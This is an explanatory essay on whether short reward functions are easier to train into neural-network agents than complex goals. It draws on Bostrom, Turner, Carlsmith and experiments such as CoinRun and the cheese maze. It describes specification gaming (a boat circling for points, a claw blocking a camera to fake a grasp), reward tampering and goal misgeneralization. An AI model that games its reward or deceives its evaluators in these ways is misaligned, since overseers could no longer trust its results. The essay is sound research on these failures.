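# Writing Down a Simple Objective Versus Getting a Learned System to Pursue It

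## What it means to state a goal and to train one in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated world. A piece of code, the reward function, scores what the agent does, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. In most systems of the last decade, the adjustable part is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of numerical parameters. The parameters start at random values, and training gradually changes them.

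Reward functions can be very short. "One point for touching the coin" takes a line or two of code, and "one point for winning the game" takes hardly more once the rules of the game are in the computer. Nobody knows how to write a comparable line for human happiness or justice. But this difference does not settle whether goals like touching the coin are easier to build into an AI than human values, because that depends on the trained network and not only on the length of the code.

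### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version of the claim that simple goals are easier to give an AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to compute digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He repeated the passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that it is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing. Because a simple goal is "easier for humans to code and easier for an AI to learn", he argued, a programmer in a hurry would tend to choose one. The comparison with pi supports the claim about coding, but Bostrom gives no separate argument in that passage for the claim about learning. In a footnote to the 2012 paper,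 he also warns that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal might not be easy in practice.

For one kind of AI, stating a goal and installing it are nearly the same thing. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes an agent that maximizes expected utility. The programmer supplies a function that assigns a number to each possible world, and the agent picks the actions that lead, on average, to the highest numbers, so writing the function also installs the goal. A neural network that learns from reward has no place where the programmer can insert such a function.

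### How reward changes a network

In a simple example, the agent is a mouse in a small grid maze that contains a piece of cheese. The reward function is one line of code that returns 1 when the mouse is on the cheese's square and 0 otherwise. The mouse's policy, which maps its observations to actions, is a neural network. The network takes in an image of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left and right, and the computer draws the next move from them.

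With random parameters the mouse wanders. Now and then a run happens to end at the cheese. The training procedure then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the moves of that run more probable, and shifts the parameter a little that way. In the simplest rule of this type, REINFORCE, the change to the parameters $\theta$ after one run is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

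where $s_t$ is what the mouse observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its move, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to that move, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the step size, and $R$ is the reward for the run. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. If the network gave "up" a probability of 25 percent at some junction and the run ended at the cheese, the figure might now be 26 percent. A run that misses the cheese has $R = 0$ and changes nothing. After a great many runs the mouse heads for the cheese with few wasted steps. The general name for training by many small changes of this sort is gradient descent. (What descends is a measure of error, in this case the expected reward with its sign flipped.)

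Only the number $R$ reaches the network from the reward function, not the code that computes it, so the network would change in the same way if a person had delivered the same rewards by pressing a button at the same moments. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this point, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become the thing the agent wants. According to Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Bostrom instead held that the reward signal is in effect a reinforcement learner's final goal. The update rule supports Turner's view to the extent that nothing in it copies the reward function into the network. Turner also predicts that reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, but this does not follow from the rule alone, since a network could in principle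 come to represent reward and aim at it.

Now suppose the cheese sits in the upper right corner of every training maze. A network that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner make the same moves and collect the same $R$, so the rule favors neither. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the parameters can both do well in training and differ elsewhere. Which one training reaches depends on accidents, such as the random starting values, and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the cheese experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a mouse in such mazes, using a more elaborate rule of the same kind, and then put the cheese in random places. The mouse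 ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

### Stating, detecting, pursuing

To build an agent that does what they want, a designer has to state the goal, detect during training whether the agent has met it, and get the network to pursue it. A designer can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

Stating a goal is harder than the coin example suggests, even when the goal looks trivial. Petersen asks whether "maximize paperclips" would cover staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at the first use. Each answer adds to the code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

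Some goals that can be stated in a few words of English cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, the standard kind of reward function, which depends only on the agent's present situation and move. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recounts a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment of the usual type, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose a mouse passes two junctions in turn and the goal is "turn the same way at both." Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards at the second. The totals for left-left and right-right must both exceed the totals for left-right and right-left. But the two good totals add up to $a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R$, and so do the two bad totals, so the good ones cannot both be larger than both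 bad ones. A designer who notices the problem can fix it with about one more line of scoring code that remembers the first turn.

The standard example of a badly stated goal comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted the agent to finish the race, and they used the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score would reflect good racing. Players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behavior that satisfies the literal objective without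 achieving the intended outcome, and by 2020 they had collected around 60 cases.

Detecting when the mouse has reached the cheese is easy in the maze, because the program that runs the maze stores both positions and need only compare them. Outside a simulator, somebody has to build the detector. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched an agent through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball with a claw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. Ngo and colleagues classify this as misspecified reward, along with cases where the goal was badly worded. For the question of short goals, it helps to separate the two, because "grasp the ball" was a good statement of what the designers wanted, and the failure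 came from the camera angle. Petersen imagines a similar failure in which a paperclip maker's reward comes from a camera pointed at a heap of paperclips, and the system may learn to stare at photographs instead. An agent that acts in the real world might even interfere with the computer that stores its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering.

The mouse in the corner shows the remaining job going wrong even though the reward function and the detector were both correct. One way to distinguish this case from the boat's is to check the score while the agent misbehaves. The circling boat earned more than a boat that raced properly, while the mouse that walks past the cheese to an empty corner earns nothing. Researchers call the mouse's failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal that called for nearly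 the same behavior as the intended goal during training. The most-cited case comes from the game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran to the end and often skipped the coin when it was elsewhere.

The line between the two failures depends somewhat on usage. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and in that broad sense, always putting the cheese in the corner was a specification error. Still, no rewording of the reward function would have helped the mouse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together, when a designer states a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

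### Three grades of "instilled"

To say that training has instilled the goal "reach the cheese" could mean any of the following, in order of how much it asks.

1. *Performance*: the agent scores well in the situations it trains on and in others like them.
2. *Pursuit*: the agent still goes after the intended goal in distinguishing cases, the situations in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different actions.
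3. *Representation*: something inside the network stands for the goal, and the agent steers by it.

The corner-seeking mouse meets the standard for performance but not for pursuit. Bostrom's phrase "easier for an AI to learn" fits any of the three readings, and even with strong evidence for the weakest, the other two could still be false.

There is plenty of direct evidence about performance, including training scores, win rates and most mathematical results about how fast a learner's reward approaches the best possible. Finding out whether a system pursues a goal takes a deliberate test. Abel and Ho note that psychologists have long run such a test on rats by moving the water in a maze and watching whether the animal keeps going to the old location. A rat that stops going there after very little further training gives evidence of a goal, while persistence would suggest a habit. Experiments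 that move a coin or a piece of cheese apply the same logic to artificial agents. Arguments from evolution, or from the imagined task of building an AI that makes as much diamond as it can, also concern pursuit, but only by analogy.

A test of pursuit can be uninformative because the agent gets stuck, which is a capability failure and reveals little about its goal, or because the situation offers nothing to pursue. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look alike. They also argue that the same behavior fits many goals of finer and finer grain. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems right as a warning against claiming to have found *the*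 goal of a system. The objection is weaker against a distinguishing case, where we judge only which of two named goals better fits what the agent did and can always refine that judgment with a further test.

Finding out whether an agent represents a goal requires examining its internals. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals when it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned component that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts the reward, so a researcher knows where to look. In an agent that consists of a single network, a goal might be spread across the parameters, or there might be none. Shah and colleagues use a definition of goal misgeneralization that deliberately leaves this open and requires only behavior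 that fits a goal. An agent could therefore count as pursuing a goal in every case anyone tries, even if it had only learned a large set of useful habits.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined one agent at both of these grades. They told GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's language model, to walk to a goal square in a grid described in text. Because the goal came from the instructions, the experiment does not show what a reward in that grid would have taught the model. In one version, the grid held a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs but picked up the key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. On that evidence, it pursued the stated goal but was also drawn to something that only looked like a goal. The researchers then trained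 probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such probes show that the information is present in the network, but showing that the agent uses it to choose its moves requires altering the activity and checking whether the moves change.

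## What theory predicts about short reward functions

The intuition that a short goal should be easy to train into a system has a formal version. Learning methods that prefer simple explanations tend to do well, and "touch the coin" is a very simple goal, so a learner with that preference should find it quickly. Whether the argument works depends on what "simple" means, and on whether it applies to the reward code or to the policy that training has to find.

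### Short in which language?

The usual measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of a thing. A string of a million zeros has a short description because "print 0 a million times" produces it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. By this measure, the one-line reward for the cheese maze is very simple.

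The length depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out, one can design a perverse language in which some intricate object of one's choice has the program "0". What limits the damage is a standard theorem. For any two languages $A$ and $B$ and any object $x$,

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c_{AB}$$

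where $K_A(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in language $A$, and $c_{AB}$ is the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. The proof is short: put the interpreter in front of any $B$ program, and the result is an $A$ program. The constant is the same for every $x$, so for an object that takes billions of bits to describe, the choice between two ordinary languages hardly matters. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

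This theorem puts little constraint on comparisons between simple goals, because which goal is simpler depends almost entirely on the language used to describe them. Suppose that in one language "reach the coin" takes 60 bits and "reach the right-hand wall" takes 80, and that the interpreters between this language and a second one take 10,000 bits each. Under the inequality, the second language could reverse the order or make one goal a hundred times as long as the other.

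The reward code for the cheese maze only has to compare two stored positions, but the network doesn't have those variables. Its behavior towards the cheese has to be built from features, which are internal quantities that respond to edges and patches of color in early layers and perhaps to whole objects in later ones. Moving right requires almost no features, while moving towards the cheese requires the network to detect the cheese anywhere in the picture and then compute a direction from its position and the layout of the walls.

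A footnote in *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests that the features a network already has also influence what it learns next. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because the change uses concepts they already have. If that is right, the network's "language" changes during training, and it differs between a network that starts from random parameters and one already trained on a lot of text. The second network could find it easy to learn a goal that would take a very long program to write down, and hard to learn one that takes a single line.

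### A page of rules and 109 million parameters

Even with the language fixed, a reward function and the policy that earns the reward can have very different lengths. The winning condition of chess fits in a paragraph. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines a policy network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, or about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter.

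Nearly all of this must be skill. A beginner and a grandmaster both want checkmate, but the grandmaster knows much more about how to get there. If some part of the network represents the aim of winning, the aim itself should not need more information than the paragraph did.

The parameter count is only an upper bound on the policy's description length, and in principle perfect chess also has a short description. A program of a few hundred lines could list every legal continuation to the end of the game and work backwards from the results, but no computer could finish running it. Ordinary description length ignores running time, and the network needs much of its size to answer at once. A short reward function plus short rules therefore gives a short description of the best policy, but gradient descent can't use that description because it can only find policies that the network can compute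 in one pass.

It would be nice to do the subtraction properly: take the whole policy, remove the skill, and see how much goal is left. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone does not allow this. They treat a policy as the output of a planner, which can turn any reward function into a policy, together with the reward function it was given. A strong chess policy then splits naturally into a competent planner and a reward for winning. But other splits give exactly the same moves:

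- a planner that ignores its reward function and always plays these moves
- a planner that looks only at the next move, with a reward of 1 for whichever move the policy in fact makes
- a planner that tries to get as *little* of that reward as possible, with the sign of the reward flipped

Describing each of these splits takes little more than describing the policy itself, so they are all about as simple as a split can be, and preferring the simplest one does not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how to infer what humans want from what they do, but the construction works for any policy. It uses only the policy's behavior, so examining the network's internals could still provide the missing information.

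### Agents with a separate place for the goal

Some agents do keep goal and skill apart. One common type of planning agent learns a model of its environment, $\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, the estimated probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. It then works out a value for every action,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and takes the action with the highest value. Here $r$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The goal appears in the formula as a term of its own. All that the agent has learned about the world is in $\hat{T}$, which stays as it is when somebody replaces $r$. Edit one line, and a coin-seeker becomes a key-seeker that plans its route to the key with the same competence as before, provided it has already learned how the world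 around the key works. For agents like this, Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build in is about right.

Training might give a neural network a similar organization. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes a clean picture in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine". The engine contains the skill needed to pursue any goal, so gradient descent could easily replace one goal with another by changing only the contents of the slot. This is the best theoretical case for expecting short goals to be easy to instill. Carlsmith contrasts it with messy goal-directedness, where goal and skill are tangled together and the goal can't be changed in a single place. A language model that takes its goal from a written instruction is closer to the clean picture, and Carlsmith notes that some worries about goal misgeneralization apply differently to agents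 built on such models, because information about the goal is so easy to access.

Even if a learned system has a separate slot for its goal, and short goals are easy to put in it, that only gives a reason to expect that training can install *some* short goal. It leaves open which one, because "go to the upper right corner" is also easy to put in a slot that fits "reach the cheese".

A further problem arises even when the right goal is in the slot exactly as written. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulated a bird that used the planning formula above. The bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the far end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can detect a worm only when they are on the same square. It lives for 10,000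 steps, and the experimenters measured success by the number of worms it ate.

The experimenters then varied the reward function, which rewarded the bird for eating and for making moves it had not made recently from the square it was on. The reward for a move was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last made that move from that square. They searched for the weights on the two parts that led the bird to eat the most worms, and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments.

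| Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0 (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird whose reward was exactly what the experimenters wanted did about 55 times worse than a bird with no goal. Its planner treats the current observation as containing everything relevant to what happens next, but where the worm can be also depends on where the bird has already looked. After the bird finds a worm at the end of a corridor, its model predicts food there again, and the bird gets stuck. The novelty reward drives it away from the imaginary worm and through the corridors one after another. The first bird failed because its model was wrong about where worms are, not because the goal hadn't been installed, since the planner used the correct reward function at every step.

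Another of their experiments used an agent without a planner, which learned a table of action values by trial and error. The agent had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave a small reward for opening a box in addition to rewarding eating. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. Agents rewarded for opening boxes spent that time learning the way to the boxes and were ready when the food arrived. Other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often but eat less.

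Singh and colleagues explain both results by the limits of the agents. An agent that learned for long enough in an unchanging environment, with a method guaranteed to reach the best policy, would do fine if trained on the true reward, but their agents had short lives or a faulty model. Engineers often work with agents that have similar limits, so they have a practical reason to train on something other than what they want, and the shortest statement of the goal may never be used for training.

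### What the reward contributes to an update

Unlike the bird, most trained networks contain no term $r$. The reward affects them only as the factor $R$ in the policy-gradient rule, where it multiplies the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action taken. $R$ is one number, while the gradient has an entry for every parameter, so multiplying by $R$ can scale the gradient or reverse its sign but can't change the proportions among its entries. Those proportions depend on the observation, the action and the network's current parameters. The reward function therefore determines which actions training strengthens and by how much, but not which of the network's reasons for an action get the credit.

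A very small example shows what can follow. An agent at a junction has to go left or right, and gets a reward of 1 if it goes to the side with the coin and 0 otherwise. It observes two cues. A big arrow on the floor gives the number $+3$ if it points right and $-3$ if it points left. The coin itself is small and gives $+1$ or $-1$. In training, the arrow always points at the coin. The policy multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results,

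$$z = w_1 x_{\text{arrow}} + w_2 x_{\text{coin}}$$

and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at zero, so at first it goes either way half the time.

For this policy the rule works out neatly. If the agent picks an action to which the policy gave probability $p$, the update is

$$\Delta(w_1, w_2) = \pm\,\alpha\, R\,(1-p)\,(x_{\text{arrow}},\, x_{\text{coin}})$$

with a plus sign for going right and a minus sign for going left. A rewarded move to the right comes with cues $(3, 1)$. A rewarded move to the left comes with cues $(-3, -1)$, and the minus sign turns these into $(3, 1)$ as well. So every reward pushes the weights in the same direction. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, the first one adds $(0.15, 0.05)$ and raises the probability of the correct turn from 50 to 62 percent. The second adds about $(0.11, 0.04)$ and brings the probability to 71 percent. The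 steps get smaller as the policy improves, but the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training goes on.

When the weights have reached $(0.6, 0.2)$, the agent turns correctly 88 percent of the time. If the arrow is then placed on the right and the coin on the left, the arrow contributes $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to $z$ and the coin contributes $0.2 \times (-1) = -0.2$. The arrow's contribution is nine times as large, so the agent follows the arrow with a probability of 83 percent. Further training in the original situations makes the agent more likely to follow the arrow, even though the reward function correctly rewards coins throughout.

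The rules "go where the arrow points" and "go where the coin is" are equally short in English and in code, but this policy needs a larger weight to follow the coin. Reaching $z = 2$ takes a weight of 0.67 using the arrow alone and 2 using the coin alone, so the squared weight is nine times as large for the coin rule. The difference depends only on the sizes of the cues. If the coin's cue had been 3 and the arrow's 1, the same reward code would have trained an agent that follows the coin.

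The usual refinements of the rule make no difference here. Many versions subtract a baseline from $R$, so that an action that earns less than the baseline pushes the weights away from itself. For a wrong turn, that push is again in the direction $(3, 1)$. Training in which the cues sometimes disagree would make a difference. Carlsmith gives a similar case, an agent trained to collect gold coins that has come to want gold things in general. If there are gold cupcakes around during training, the agent wastes time on them and gets less reward, so gradient descent weakens the broader want, but this pressure is absent if there are none.

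A real network is nonlinear and learns its own features, so the relative sizes of the cues change during training and nobody can predict them. The example shows that training on a correct, one-line reward can produce a proxy goal without any malfunction, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Most functions that fit a neural network's training data behave erratically on other inputs, so a network equally likely to learn any of them would be useless on new data. Neural networks succeed partly because they are strongly biased towards simple functions.

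Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias toward simple functions before any training. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. They set its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, none should have come up twice. Instead, some came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. The frequencies fit a simple curve. On that curve, the most common function comes up about once in 90 draws, and the rarest are about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

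The theory behind the experiment gives an upper bound on the probability of drawing a function $f$,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K(f) + b}$$

where $K(f)$ is an approximation to the description length of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The intuition is that of typing programs at random: any particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so things with short programs come up far more often. Valle Pérez and colleagues say plainly that the bound does not prove that a given kind of network has the bias. It only describes the form the bias takes if there is one, and that is why they had to measure. They approximated description length by how well a standard compression method shortens the function's list of outputs. Other measures agreed roughly but not exactly, and which one best captures the regularities of the real world is an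 open question. So the problem of the language is still there, in a milder form.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken networks' simplicity bias and test the effect on generalization. For a long time nobody could do this, so one could object that something else about networks made them generalize. The researchers used networks with a certain activation function, in which a wider spread of the random starting parameters weakens the bias. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was correct, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them evenly does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and those with the weakened bias did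 significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

The weakened networks still favored simplicity, with the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A bias of $2^{-K}$ just cancels that growth, so if the bias is noticeably weaker, complicated functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

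These results concern the simplicity of the entire mapping from inputs to outputs, which for an agent is the policy, so they don't show that short goals are easy to instill. As chess shows, a short goal can require a very complicated policy. A bias towards simple policies favors the short goal only if pursuing it is also simple. Where "always go right" earns as much in training as "find the coin", the bias favors going right. A finding from Mingard and colleagues points in this direction. When networks with the strong bias had seen half of the cases, the function they most often settled on was typically simpler than the target.

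But the same bias helps once the training situations exclude the simpler rules. If the coin is in a different place in every level, "always go right" no longer fits, and a general rule for finding the coin is far simpler than a memorized route for each level.

Both studies cover classification networks, mostly small ones, with no rewards or actions. An agent's training data also depend on its own behavior, which complicates the comparison. Mingard and colleagues find that random sampling predicts fairly well which functions gradient descent reaches, but they expect the training procedure to add its own biases and suspect that these matter a great deal in large models such as GPT-4. Researchers can also measure the simplicity of a particular trained network with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much its parameters can vary without hurting performance.

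### Does the agent end up wanting reward?

The two-cue agent learned to follow something that correlated with reward. Turner predicts that even a cleverer agent would not look past cues like the arrow and the coin to aim at the reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot would be a reward optimizer if it went for the button instead of the trash.

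Turner's main reason is that training strengthened the computations that led to rewarded actions, and these were for recognizing trash, grasping it and finding the can. The robot may later learn that the button changes its own parameters. But no rewarded action has ever come from a wish to have the button pressed, so knowing this gives the robot no motive to get it pressed.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by saying that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching the goal, and for reaching red things, just as much as for getting reward. This is a good answer, but it gives no more reason to expect an agent that wants the goal than one that wants red things, and in the two-cue case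 training produced the wrong one. In most of Turner's examples the agent comes to care about the task, such as putting away trash, but the argument from selection does not establish that this will happen.

Textbook theorems guarantee that certain methods will reach the policy with the highest reward. One such method, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, the method would eventually send the agent there. Turner replies that the theorems assume exploration that no real agent could survive, such as trying every action at least once. Even in simulation, knowing which policy a reward function ranks highest does not tell us which one a learner will reach. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes simulated agents with a capped reward for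 being satiated that abandoned their task, although abandoning it was not the best policy for that reward.

The essay describes conditions that would weaken its conclusion. If an agent already acts with reward in mind, reward will strengthen that tendency too. If it trains on many unrelated tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, all of them could reinforce the habit of thinking about reward, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only by its own task. Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay does not analyze. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment to plan with.

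That limit matters because some planning systems do use reward to choose their actions. Singh's bird computes its next move from the reward function. In a program like AlphaZero, which searches ahead with the help of a network, wins and losses found by the search can override the network's initial estimates, and those estimates matter less as the search goes deeper. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every possible computable world, maximizes reward by definition, but doubts that any real trained system comes close to it. For systems in between, the extent to which reward determines their actions seems to depend on how much they rely on search rather than on the trained network. A search that stops after a few moves relies on the network's estimates, and the network, like any other trained function, could have learned a proxy.

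The restriction to model-free methods is also less firm than it looks, because such a method can train a network to follow a procedure that itself pursues reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, only one of which pays out at any time, and the paying lever occasionally changes. A network with no inputs or memory, trained with REINFORCE while the left lever is paying, learns to pull left. After a change, it keeps pulling left until many more updates have undone the habit. A network with memory, trained by the same rule over many changes and given its past pulls and payouts as input, can learn to try the other lever after a few failures in a row. It does so even after training has stopped and its parameters are frozen.

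Both networks were trained on reward with the same formula, but only the second also observes the reward and uses it to choose levers. More elaborate networks of this kind could learn to predict and plan. So a trained network may have a goal even if its training rule doesn't include one, and that goal may not be the payout. If a bell had rung with every payout during training, the second network might have learned to change levers when the bell stopped ringing, rather than when the payouts stopped. The difference would show only on a machine with a broken bell.

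## Agents that learned a proxy from a correct reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. Touching the coin ends the level and earns the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many as they like, and the agent can't rely on a memorized route. With enough levels and enough training, agents learned to play almost perfectly.

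Langosco and colleagues asked what agents learn to pursue when they train on game levels that vary a great deal but always have a coin at the right-hand end.

### Running past the coin

The experimenters trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents saw only the pixels of the current screen. After training, the experimenters put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents that started training from different random parameters did the same.

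The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a policy that picked at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

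In a cleaner comparison, Shah and colleagues ran their own copy of the CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was invisible, and it earned almost exactly as much as when the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly, but they clearly weren't pursuing it.

### Right, or to the wall?

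In training, the coin sat next to a wall that closed off the level, so the agents might have learned to go to that wall instead of simply going right. To tell these two proxy goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

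The result was different for another part of the same agent. PPO trains two components together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic predicts from the screen how much reward the agent will go on to collect. Training uses this prediction as the baseline for judging the actor's moves, but the actor plays without the critic once training is over.

The experimenters gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, then fell as the agent ran through it. So the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall and the actor had learned to go right, and neither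 had learned to respond to the coin.

A likely explanation is that the two components had different jobs. The critic had to predict when a reward was near, and in training the wall was a perfect sign of that. The actor only had to pick the next move, and moving right was useful for most of a level, whether or not the wall was in view. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) reports a related difference in the family of games that includes CoinRun. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's features carried 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in than shared features did, while the critic's carried 35 percent more. Langosco's actor and critic shared most of their network, so this doesn't directly explain the CoinRun result, but it suggests that the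 two jobs favor different information.

The disagreement between the actor and the critic also complicates the idea that a trained agent has a goal stored somewhere inside it. A researcher who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Even if the critic had learned to value the coin, the actor might not have gone after it.

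### Cheese in the corner and too many keys

The mouse that went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese had learned a place rather than a direction as its proxy. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization because reaching a particular corner of an unfamiliar maze takes skill.

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys, and uses up one key on each chest it opens. It gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so an agent that hunts for keys and opens chests as it comes across them does very well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures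 of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests stood unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned it because keys come up more often than rewards do. The penalty for collecting extra keys is also small, because training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A 50-step detour before the last chest therefore lowers that chest's value by about 5 percent ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$).

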